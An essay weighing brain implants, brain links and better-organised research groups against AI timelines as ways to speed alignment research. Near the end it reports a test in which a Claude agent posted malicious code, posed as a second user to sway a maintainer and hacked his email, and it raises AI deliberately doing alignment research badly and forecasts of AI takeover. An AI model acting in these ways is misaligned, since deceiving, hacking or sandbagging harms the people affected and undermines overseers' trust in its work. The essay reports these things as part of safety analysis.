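Wei Dai gave a hypothetical example in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). (FAI, or friendly AI, is an older name for aligned AI.) In the example, dangerous AI takes 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while alignment takes 2,000 units and gets one a year. Dangerous AI arrives after 100 years, when alignment researchers have done 100 units, a twentieth of what they need. If both fields grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35 years, and alignment researchers have still done only 100 units. Wei Dai still thought the faster world was worse, because it leaves less time for something else to change the outcome.

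An equal speed-up can change the order if some of the work doesn't depend on how clever people are. In these invented cases, everyone's thinking becomes twice as fast:

| Case | Years until dangerous AI | Years until alignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the work is thinking | 20, falling to 10 | 24, falling to 12 | Alignment still comes second |
| AI also needs 12 years of building data centres | 8 + 12 = 20, falling to 4 + 12 = 16 | 24, falling to 12 | Alignment moves from second to first |
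| Alignment also needs 10 years of persuading companies to use it | 20, falling to 10 | 8 + 10 = 18, falling to 4 + 10 = 14 | Alignment moves from first to second |

Companies need enormous data centres, which is a reason for hope. But TsviBT points out that politicians and the public also need time to understand the danger and agree on rules, and enhancing researchers does little to shorten that time.

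A halt to AI development, which Yudkowsky and Soares want first, would give alignment researchers much more time. But it might not stop theoretical capabilities research, because governments can't find a theorist working on an ordinary computer as easily as they can find a large data centre. This research also depends most on difficult ideas, so TsviBT expects amplification to speed it up more than it would speed up big training runs. Enhanced theorists could therefore bring dangerous AI closer even during a halt.

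### The reversal test

TsviBT's shortest argument for amplification has three lines:

1. Making people less intelligent would not lower the risk from AI.
2. The present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest one.
3. So making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk.

This adapts a test from Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006). When people think it would be bad to raise some quantity, we should ask them whether it would be good to lower it. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the current value is better than any slightly higher or lower one. Few values are, so they should explain why this one is. If they can't, they may just prefer what is familiar.

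Bostrom and Ord also describe a thought experiment in which a chemical gets into the water and slightly damages everyone's brain. Doctors compensate with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than people were before the accident. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to prevent this, so it is hard to see why enhancing people would have been wrong without the accident.

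Opponents can argue that the present level is best, perhaps because evolution has already found the best value, or that we should leave it alone because the change would cost too much or the possible losses are too great. Bostrom and Ord reject all three arguments in the case of intelligence. They answer the worry about losses partly by arguing that cleverer people would be better at foreseeing and preventing threats to humanity. That may be true of pandemics, but whether it is true of AI is the point in dispute. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they missed one way of answering it.

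The weakest part of TsviBT's version of the test is its first line. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast can consistently believe that slightly less able AI developers would be safer. Yudkowsky came close to this view in 2013. Asked whether a world with dumber politicians would have a better chance, Yudkowsky said yes, if they slowed economic growth or cut science funding without making other relevant decisions worse. A person with that view isn't favoring the status quo, so the test wouldn't reveal a bias toward it.

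The second line of argument also weakens as the change gets bigger. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that their test gives a less definite answer for very large changes, and TsviBT wants people seven standard deviations above the mean. The second essay also gives a reason to favour the present level. Societies have learned to regulate people as they are now, and might struggle to tell when much abler people were mistaken or lying. The reversal test is a good reply to vague unease about enhancement, but it can't show which field would gain more.

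### Do good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones?

TsviBT also argues that it takes much less understanding to build an AI that causes havoc than one that does good. Similarly, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Good outcomes therefore need more ideas, so people who are better at having ideas should contribute more to good outcomes than to bad ones.

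The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In Wei Dai's example, alignment takes twice as much work as dangerous AI, and doubling everyone's productivity doesn't help alignment get finished first. A harder problem needs more thought in total, but it doesn't necessarily benefit more when the people working on it become more able.

TsviBT gives a better reason to expect more able researchers to help alignment more than capabilities. Capabilities researchers can try something, watch it fail and try again, so they can use experiments and computing power in place of insight. If alignment has to work the first time, its researchers must get much further by thought alone. A commenter on Nate Soares's post *A note about differential technological development* agrees that smarter people could matter a great deal for alignment, while companies might reach advanced AI just by scaling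 up and adjusting what they already have.

In the second essay, however, TsviBT argues that alignment also depends unusually heavily on patience, humility and finding flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ measures poorly. If so, a device that raised only IQ would still leave alignment research short of these traits. Suppose the device doubles the speed of work that depends on IQ, and such work makes up 90% of capabilities research but only half of alignment research. By Amdahl's formula, capabilities research becomes 1.8 times as fast and alignment research only 1.3 times. Which field would speed up more depends on the actual shares, which nobody has measured.

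### Ideas that have to come in order

TsviBT also thinks alignment research is harder to divide among many people:

1. Capabilities researchers can test many ideas at once and combine the ones that work.
2. Alignment researchers have few useful experiments to run, and each of them must understand the known obstacles before looking for a way round.
3. So extra talent speeds up capabilities research more.

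TsviBT draws a comparison with P versus NP. Mathematicians have shown that whole families of proofs can't settle that problem, and someone who hasn't learned those results will probably waste years attempting a proof from one of those families.

Soares illustrates the problem with an invented example in which aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years. Many people can share 900 of them. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, because every step depends on the one before. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also gets all the shared work done, because the four projects can't be finished in 24 years.

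Christiano appears to reject this view of alignment, according to a reply in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*. Alignment researchers also have more to experiment on than they once did, including agents that have escaped and hacked other companies. TsviBT would answer that the most important problems appear only in much more powerful systems.

Even if TsviBT is right that alignment ideas have to come in order, the conclusion confuses having more researchers with having better ones. The need for sequence is a reason to prefer amplification to recruitment. If a chain of ideas takes one person 25 years, adding a thousand people can't shorten it, but someone who works through it 1.5 times as fast will finish in under 17. Katja Grace made a similar point about economic growth in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*. When each person gets more done, one researcher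 can do in sequence what would otherwise take several, each of whom would first have to learn the field. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly distinguishes between running more AI researchers and making each one more intelligent.

The size of the gain may matter too. TsviBT thinks alignment benefits mainly from a few extremely able people, while capabilities research can also use many who are only somewhat cleverer. If so, even a small gain for everyone could favour alignment, as long as enough of the extremely able people choose to work on it. A small gain increases the number of people at the highest levels of ability by the largest factor. The half-standard-deviation rise that gives seven times as many people above 160 gives only about three times as many above 130.

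### Where the new talent would go

TsviBT worries that more able researchers wouldn't make AI safer. Very able people often like ambitious technical puzzles, and AI companies offer them those along with money and status. The companies have kept attracting recruits despite years of public warnings about AI's dangers. Enhanced people would hear the same warnings and get the same offers, so most of them might go into capabilities research.

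This is probably true, but it isn't enough to show that amplification does harm. If there are ten capabilities researchers for every alignment researcher and enhanced people divide in the same way, both fields speed up by the same factor. Alignment loses ground only if enhanced people are more likely to choose capabilities research than today's researchers are. That might happen, because rich companies could recruit them deliberately, and might hurry for fear that enhanced people would otherwise overtake or stop them.

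TsviBT's first essay replies that if society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, fixing society is a hard problem that also needs clever people. It adds that a world with millions of geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AI. Both points may hold over a century, but they are much less reassuring over a decade, because a salary can change someone's career long before anyone reforms the incentives behind it.

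The people who enhance themselves may also be unusually reckless. Anyone who uses an unproven method has decided to ignore some reasons for caution, and TsviBT suspects that such people would ignore warnings about AI as well. Countries that defied an international ban on enhancement might defy rules on AI too. People who became cleverer than everyone around them could easily overrate their own judgement.

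Accepting the risk of an implant, though, is different from imposing a risk on others. Living kidney donors accept surgery they don't need because they care about someone else. Someone who got an implant to work on alignment might be more like a kidney donor than a daredevil. Doctors can also turn volunteers away, as they do in any trial, though a clinic that sold implants to anyone who could pay would have less reason to.

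### Would abler people see the danger sooner?

TsviBT even thinks it might be good to have cleverer people leading capabilities research:

1. Most of these leaders don't want everyone to die.
2. Cleverer people work out consequences sooner, as some did when they saw the first thousand cases of a pandemic.
3. People find it harder to deceive themselves about a danger they understand concretely.
4. So abler leaders would notice that they were building a "self-detonating terabomb" and stop.

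Those who carried on would find it awkward to dismiss warnings from people who were visibly smarter and better informed. All this depends on the danger being as great as TsviBT believes. If the danger is smaller, more able people should notice that instead.

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* objects that about 11 million people should already have an IQ above 145, yet almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are not trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Ten years ago they might never have thought about it, but the commenter says they no longer have that excuse. The commenter concludes that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter and act accordingly, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence, so more intelligence could create new strategic problems without helping anyone solve them.

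TsviBT replied that 11 million is too high, because it assumes a worldwide average IQ of 100. With an average of 90, the figure falls to about a million. The commenter then estimated the number country by country and got roughly six or seven million.

The exact number of very intelligent people working on AI risk matters less than how their rate compares with the general population's. Suppose 2,000 people work on AI risk and 200 of them have an IQ above 145. If seven million people score that high, one in 35,000 of them works on it. The rate for people in general is one in four million, so the high scorers are over 100 times as likely to do so. "Almost none" is compatible with a strong link between intelligence and concern about AI. The commenter is still right that intelligence is nowhere near enough by itself, and very intelligent people are probably just as overrepresented in capabilities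 research.

TsviBT's main answer is that strategic competence needs both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. A higher IQ lets people with those traits do much more, but people without them can make up for the lack only slowly and with a lot of effort. If this is right, it favours methods that work on adults, because their past decisions are evidence of their strategic judgement, while nobody can tell whether an embryo will have good judgement.

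Psychologists have studied whether intelligence protects people from myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's own side. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, conclude that it offers little protection. In one experiment, American students were much more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to accept a German ban on an equally dangerous American car, and the more intelligent students were just as biased as the others.

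*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), by Dan Kahan and colleagues, suggests that ability can make bias worse. The study showed 1,111 Americans a small table of results. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among those who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Users did worse, since 75% of them improved compared with 84% of the others, but the raw counts make the cream look effective. People who were good with numbers got this right more often. When the same numbers were about gun control and crime, they did well mainly if the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most politically divided.

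A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues in 2021 did not clearly reproduce this. *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2021) offers a possible explanation. Ability seemed to strengthen the effect of people's existing beliefs about the facts, but it didn't strengthen the effect of their political identity. Relying on existing beliefs can be reasonable, since a person with good grounds for a belief should be suspicious of one table that contradicts it.

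So cleverer people probably aren't more biased towards their own side, but they don't seem much less biased either. This counts against TsviBT's hope for capabilities researchers, whose salaries and reputations give them a reason to favour one side. It also counts against Yudkowsky's hope that augmented people would notice when they were rationalising. But the evidence comes from short tests on people of fairly ordinary ability, and someone far above the present human range might be different.

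### When ability outruns wisdom

TsviBT compares the danger of raising intelligence without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength. The child would do little harm if it also gained an adult's self-control, but strength alone would be disastrous. People can raise only the traits they can measure, and they can measure IQ. If wisdom is largely separate from IQ, and clever people's unwise use of technology is already the main threat, then raising IQ alone makes things worse.

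niplav is less sure that wisdom is a separate trait. Perhaps some people worry about AI just because they happened to come across convincing arguments. A BCI that helped people get through more arguments would then make more of them worry. TsviBT adds that good judgement is partly a difficult mental task, which cleverer people should do better. Both replies have some force, but the stimulation experiments have mostly improved memory or reaction speed, which are further from wisdom than IQ is. A 45-minute lesson has better evidence behind it as a cure for overconfidence.

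### Starting with someone whose motives are good

If enhancement can't be relied on to make people wiser, it might be safer to start with people who are already wise. Bostrom calls a version of this "augmentation", in which developers take a mind that already has good motives and make it more intelligent, so they don't have to design the motives themselves. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), lists it among four ways to give a superintelligence acceptable motives. The others are to write the motives down directly, to limit its goals to a small part of the world, and to have it work out what people would want. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on much the same idea as augmentation when they call humans "pre-aligned".

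The plan assumes that somebody can recognise good motives, that those motives will survive the enhancement, and that they will still be good enough when the person has far more power. The medical evidence on changed values gives some reason to doubt that motives always survive. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, limits its claim about human desires to "at least at the start", and one reader argues in the discussion that extra abilities could upset the brain's control over itself. niplav worries that enhanced people might become drunk with power.

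The people now building advanced AI have human brains and emotions, and many of them sincerely want to help, but ordinary good motives may not be enough to make AI safe. Augmentation therefore works best when the people augmented are chosen from those whose judgement others have watched for years, and when the enhancement is modest enough that this record still helps predict their judgement afterwards.

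### Could only alignment researchers have it?

Choosing who gets enhanced would solve several of these problems. niplav thinks BCIs could be pivotal if a company with a strong lead supplied them only to organisations working on alignment.

TsviBT assumes that this won't happen. Anyone who invents a powerful way to make people cleverer has a strong moral reason to share it. Keeping it for a chosen few would be wrong, and it would also be impractical because it would cause justified conflict. TsviBT is thinking mainly of genetic methods, which parents already use in a simpler form to screen embryos for disease. Assuming open access is also a harder test, because if amplification is good even when everyone can have it, it would be better still if only careful people could.

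The argument is weaker for implants. A new implant needs surgeons, specialised equipment and regulators' approval, so only a few people can have it at first and somebody has to choose them. But this restriction would be hard to maintain. The manufacturer would want more customers, AI companies could outbid any charity, and governments would want implants for their own scientists. An enhanced alignment researcher could also take a job in capabilities research.

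Some alignment research makes AI more capable even if the researchers never move to capabilities work. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly for safety, and it then helped turn language models into popular products. Commenters on Soares's post raise the same problem with methods for supervising AI, which often make systems more capable when they work.

Alignment researchers seem more likely to get a temporary head start with the device than permanent control of it. Suppose they work twice as fast for five years before anyone else gets it. They do ten years' work, which puts them five years ahead of where they would have been. Once everyone else works twice as fast too, that lead shrinks to two and a half years, because five years' work now takes half as long.

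## Forecasts of when each route could help, set against forecasts of AI

An implant can help alignment researchers only if it is available before AI becomes too powerful to control. Nobody has built an implant that makes healthy people think better, so any date for one is a guess. But companies have taken other brain devices through trials and approval, which gives some idea of how long those steps take.

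### Five steps to an enhanced researcher

BrainGate's first patient got an implant in 2004, and the FDA cleared LINK, the first US pivotal trial of an implantable BCI, 22 years later. That gap is a pessimistic guide to development times, because Cyberkinetics, the company behind the first trial, gave up the project within about five years and left it to academics with no product to sell. Neuralink went from its first patient to a pivotal trial in under three years, though it took more than seven years to reach that patient.

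Two older devices won FDA approval. Surgeons began using modern DBS for tremor in 1987, and the FDA approved it for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease in 2002. NeuroPace makes an implant that detects the start of a seizure and stimulates the brain to stop it. The company began its pivotal trial in 2005, published the results in 2011 and won approval in 2013.

The table gives a rough range for each step, in years from the end of 2026.

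| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a pivotal trial | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Win approval for patients | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Get permission to operate on healthy people | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Show a cognitive gain | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Train researchers to use it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 16 | 30 |
| Ready by the end of | 2033 | 2042 | 2056 |

Only the first two rows are based on much history. The fast figure for the trial is two years, which is how long AiSeek reports that LINK will follow each participant, so it allows no time for recruiting participants.

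No regulator has approved a brain implant for healthy people, which is why the range in the third row is so wide. In the United States a doctor may legally use an approved device for an unapproved purpose, so one willing surgeon could shorten this step. But the manufacturer couldn't advertise that use, and many hospitals wouldn't allow it.

The fourth row covers only testing, so it leaves out the biggest problem, which is developing a device that enhances reasoning. LINK's implant lets people move a cursor, and there is no reason to expect it to improve anyone's reasoning. If an enhancing device took as long to develop as Neuralink's first one did, and nobody started until LINK had finished, the middle date would move from 2042 to about 2050.

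Advocates reasonably reply that alignment needs a few hundred enhanced people, not a product on the market. A company could seek permission now for a small trial in healthy volunteers and skip the first two steps. With the fast figures for the other three, the first enhanced researchers could be at work by the end of 2030. This is the best case for implants, but it assumes that someone already has a device worth testing. An ethics board would also want to see a likely benefit before it let surgeons open healthy people's skulls.

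Some people hope BCIs could help sooner in a different way. In *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Tom Burns considers whether BCIs could, within five years, help people oversee AI systems in real time and intervene faster. An experimental device could be ready by then, but it would still have to outperform a keyboard and mouse, and so far even the best implants only match a mouse.

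### How Neuralink's forecasts turned out

Elon Musk has been forecasting Neuralink's progress for almost ten years, so we can check how well he has done.

| Date | Musk's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | A product for severe brain injuries in about four years | No approved product after nine and a half years |
| April 2017 | Use by people with no disability in eight to ten years | In late 2026, every trial is still for patients |
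| July 2019 | A first human implant by the end of 2020, he hoped | January 2024 |
| November 2022 | A first human implant in about six months | 14 months |

The two predicted events that happened took about three times and a little over twice as long as he said. If the fast timetable of seven years is too short by the same factors, an enhancing implant would arrive between about 2042 and 2047.

Blindsight, Neuralink's implant for restoring sight, is also behind schedule. Musk had hoped to put one in a person in 2025, but at the end of October 2026 he said that it was technically ready and still waiting for permission for trials (Стаценко, 2026, *Илон Маск анонсировал готовность нейроимпланта от Neuralink*). Neuralink's trials page lists a blind cat called Kaya as the first animal of her kind to receive a visual implant. According to the Drey Dossier, a Substack newsletter critical of Neuralink,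 a trial in the United Arab Emirates has passed its planned completion date without a public count of its participants.

Musk's boldest claim no longer has a date. The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) reports him as saying that the technology could "one day" give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities". Without a date, the claim can't be proven wrong or used for planning.

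Lateness isn't the same as failure, though. Neuralink did put implants in people, and they do work.

### Links between brains, and better groups

A useful link between two researchers' brains would take longer to develop than a single implant, because both people would need a device that reads and stimulates. Showing in animals that a link can pass on a rule and not just a cue would come first, and might take two to five years. Building a safe two-way implant with around 10,000 connections and testing it in patients might take another five to fifteen years. Showing that linked people solve problems better than people who simply talk might take three to ten more.

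That gives a total of 10 to 30 years, or between 2036 and 2056. Even this may be optimistic, because in the 12 years since Rao's team published its first link between people, nobody has got much beyond sending one bit at a time. A link that needed no surgery could arrive sooner, but no one has a plausible way to make it carry an idea.

Labs could organise their research groups better without surgery or regulatory approval. A lab could give its researchers a 45-minute lesson in probability next week. The Good Judgment Project needed one year of forecasts to pick its superforecasters, and a lab could run a similar contest on questions that resolve within a few months. A proper trial, in which several labs randomly assigned teams to different ways of working, might take two years. The first gains could therefore come in 2027, and good evidence about them could be available by 2029.

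AI may soon forecast better than people. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, wrote that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the full report is very different from that summary. Even if the date is right, alignment researchers would still need good judgement to decide when to believe an AI.

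### Three years, or thirty?

Forecasts of AI are spread even more widely than these timetables, partly because they are about different events.

Paul Christiano gives the earliest warning. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and meaningful risk within six to twelve months, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*. He puts the risk for the coming year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. By a takeover he means that AI systems are in charge and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military (quoted in full by Wells (2026), in *Driverless*). According to Patel, Christiano separately estimates the chance that AI becomes able to take over, putting the chance of superintelligence that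 could overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says it is slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects AI to greatly speed up its own development after that. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software alone can keep such a loop going for long without more chips and data. He gives it a 10 to 20% chance of happening within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil seems to have moved towards earlier dates, since an earlier interview Patel held with him and a colleague opens with a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". Patel himself now expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*,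 Patel, 2026).

Groups of forecasters tend to give later dates. Sentinel, a forecasting team, gives a median of 2039 for AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, with a range from 2028 to 2050. The forecast assumes no slowdown and no catastrophe before then.

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its milestone is a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

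The "if so" makes these probabilities conditional on the milestone ever being reached. Multiplying them by the 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On the experts' numbers, the chance passes 50% some years after 2050.

The panel may be underestimating how fast AI will progress. In the same survey, held in April and May 2026, the median expert forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

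### Which routes could arrive in time

| If powerful AI arrives | Better-organised groups | Enhancing implant | Link between brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 (Christiano's three years) | In time, with a modest gain | Too late | Too late |
| Around 2040 (Sentinel, Erdil) | In time | Only if most steps go quickly | Only on the fastest timetable |
| Around 2050 (the expert panel) | In time | In time on the middle timetable, if someone has developed the device by then | Possible, if a link can carry ideas at all |

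So the case for implants depends heavily on whose forecast we believe. The expert panel's forecast implies a roughly three in four chance that its milestone won't have arrived by the end of 2042, the middle date for an implant. If Christiano or Kokotajlo is right, implants would probably arrive after the period that matters, unless people stop AI development. For comparison, a genetically enhanced child born in 2032 would turn 25 in 2057.

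Each route also has to arrive years before dangerous AI does, because researchers need time to use what they have gained. Suppose dangerous AI arrives 13 years from now, at the end of 2039. Better organisation that made researchers 10% more productive from today would add 1.3 years' worth of work by then. An implant that doubled their speed for the last three years would add three years' worth. On these figures, a lab that could pay for only one should choose the implant if it has more than about a 43% chance of working on schedule (1.3/3). If dangerous AI arrives at the end of 2030 instead, better organisation adds about five months of work and the implant adds nothing.

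This way of counting may be wrong if alignment is too hard for anyone alive, as Yudkowsky and TsviBT think. In that case, another 1.3 years of ordinary work won't solve it, and even a small chance of producing much abler people may be worth more.

### AI as the extra researcher

The strongest alternative to all three routes is to have AI do the research. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability within four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, but Christiano now hopes for something close to that plan.

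In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how good AI has become at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI development, including one kind about making models resist malicious prompts. A person or an AI model proposed each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so nobody scored well just by being a good programmer. Each attempt could use one powerful chip for up to 40 hours.

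The score compares a model's efficiency with that of the best human attempt on each problem. If the best human attempt needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain result and a model needs 10, the model scores 2. The human attempts came from 24 people with relevant research experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, though with only eight problems the true figure could be from about 1.2 to 4.4. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person.

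No brain stimulation experiment has produced anything like this, and the models are still improving. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for the 24 months that LINK will follow a patient, efficiency would increase 256-fold. That would be a rash prediction. Another measure in the same study, the quality of the models' final results regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months. At that rate, it would roughly triple in two years.

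This speed also makes an implant less useful for supervising AI. By niplav's argument, a device that doubles a person's ability gains them only the time AI takes to double its own, which is between three and fifteen months on the two measures.

But TasteVal leaves out what alignment researchers find hardest. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so nobody had to decide what was worth studying. Every problem also came with a quick and reliable score, whereas alignment researchers often can't say what a good score would be. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, but with so few problems this could be chance.

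They also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' submissions. Many combined or adapted known methods, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the result counts less against the models.

The models were also less careful than the best human experts about checking whether an improvement was real. The experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated experiments to check their results. This is close to the self-deception that Yudkowsky and Soares most want to remove from human researchers.

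Jaffe and Sherburn also mention TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark that tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. It is closer to alignment, but it scores models by their agreement with experts, so a model that shared the experts' blind spots would do very well.

### Can people trust the help?

A bigger objection is that an AI system might do alignment research badly on purpose, and we would be asking it to work out whether we can trust it.

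Christiano's lecture included a recent example in which the UK AI Security Institute gave a Claude agent a challenge, and the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second identity to pose as an ordinary user and argue that the code was reasonable. It also hacked the maintainer's email. According to Field, Christiano used this example to show that AI systems are learning to get a high score by whatever means work. Such an agent might use similar tactics to get an alignment proposal accepted.

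The best reply is that people don't have to trust a helper whose work they can check. A computer can verify a formal proof, whoever wrote it. Researchers can rerun an experiment, and they can test a method for finding hidden flaws on models they have planted flaws in. A lot of alignment work can be checked in ways like these, and AI can already do much of it.

But someone still has to decide whether a method that works on today's models will also work on a superintelligence, and no test can settle that in advance. Patel writes that Christiano expects better grading and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, and hopes AI will find the methods needed after that. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would know how to check what AI found. If they are right, abler people would be most valuable as checkers. AI would make them more necessary, and they would be needed sooner,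 so a device that might arrive in 2042 could be too late.

### Could AI build the devices faster?

AI could probably design electrodes, improve decoders and plan animal experiments much faster than people do now. Some people think this makes today's timetables for neurotechnology obsolete.

AI can't shorten everything. If a regulator wants to know whether an implant changes someone's personality within two years, the study has to last two years. If six of the 16 years in the middle timetable are spent waiting like this, and AI makes the other ten years of work go five times as fast, the total falls to eight years. The implant then arrives at the end of 2034 instead of 2042.

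That would be a big improvement, but AI able to do this would probably be just as useful for building better AI, with less waiting. Faster neurotechnology therefore helps mainly if companies stop at that level of AI and use it for other things. Trust is also a problem again, because a lab would be letting an AI system of uncertain loyalty design something that alters the brains of the people who are supposed to judge it.

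### What a pause would change

Christiano wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms immediately. As Patel describes his reasoning, China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the companies then couldn't slow down even if they saw it going wrong. Christiano would let them resume once they could protect their models and research secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sees a 50% chance of disaster if everyone presses ahead as fast as possible, and wants alignment as well as security to be ready first.

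Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. He and Kokotajlo do agree that the world needs a serious plan and that antagonising China is a mistake if the plan might include a global treaty.

Which routes a pause would help depends on how long it lasts. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive at the end of 2030, and enhanced researchers would need ten years to solve alignment. On the fast timetable for implants, the researchers would finish at the end of 2043, so the pause would have to last 13 years. On the middle timetable, it would have to last 22 years. A pause of two or three years to improve security would give ordinary researchers more time and let labs test better ways of working, but it would do almost nothing for implants.

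Long pauses are also harder to keep. Every government in the agreement would have to stick to it through several changes of leader, while chips got cheaper and theorists came up with new ideas. If companies kept building data centres during the pause, progress could be very fast once it ended. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their plan needs a pause of this length. Anyone who thinks a pause could last only a few years has much less reason to fund implants, and more reason to start with the researchers and AI systems that already exist.
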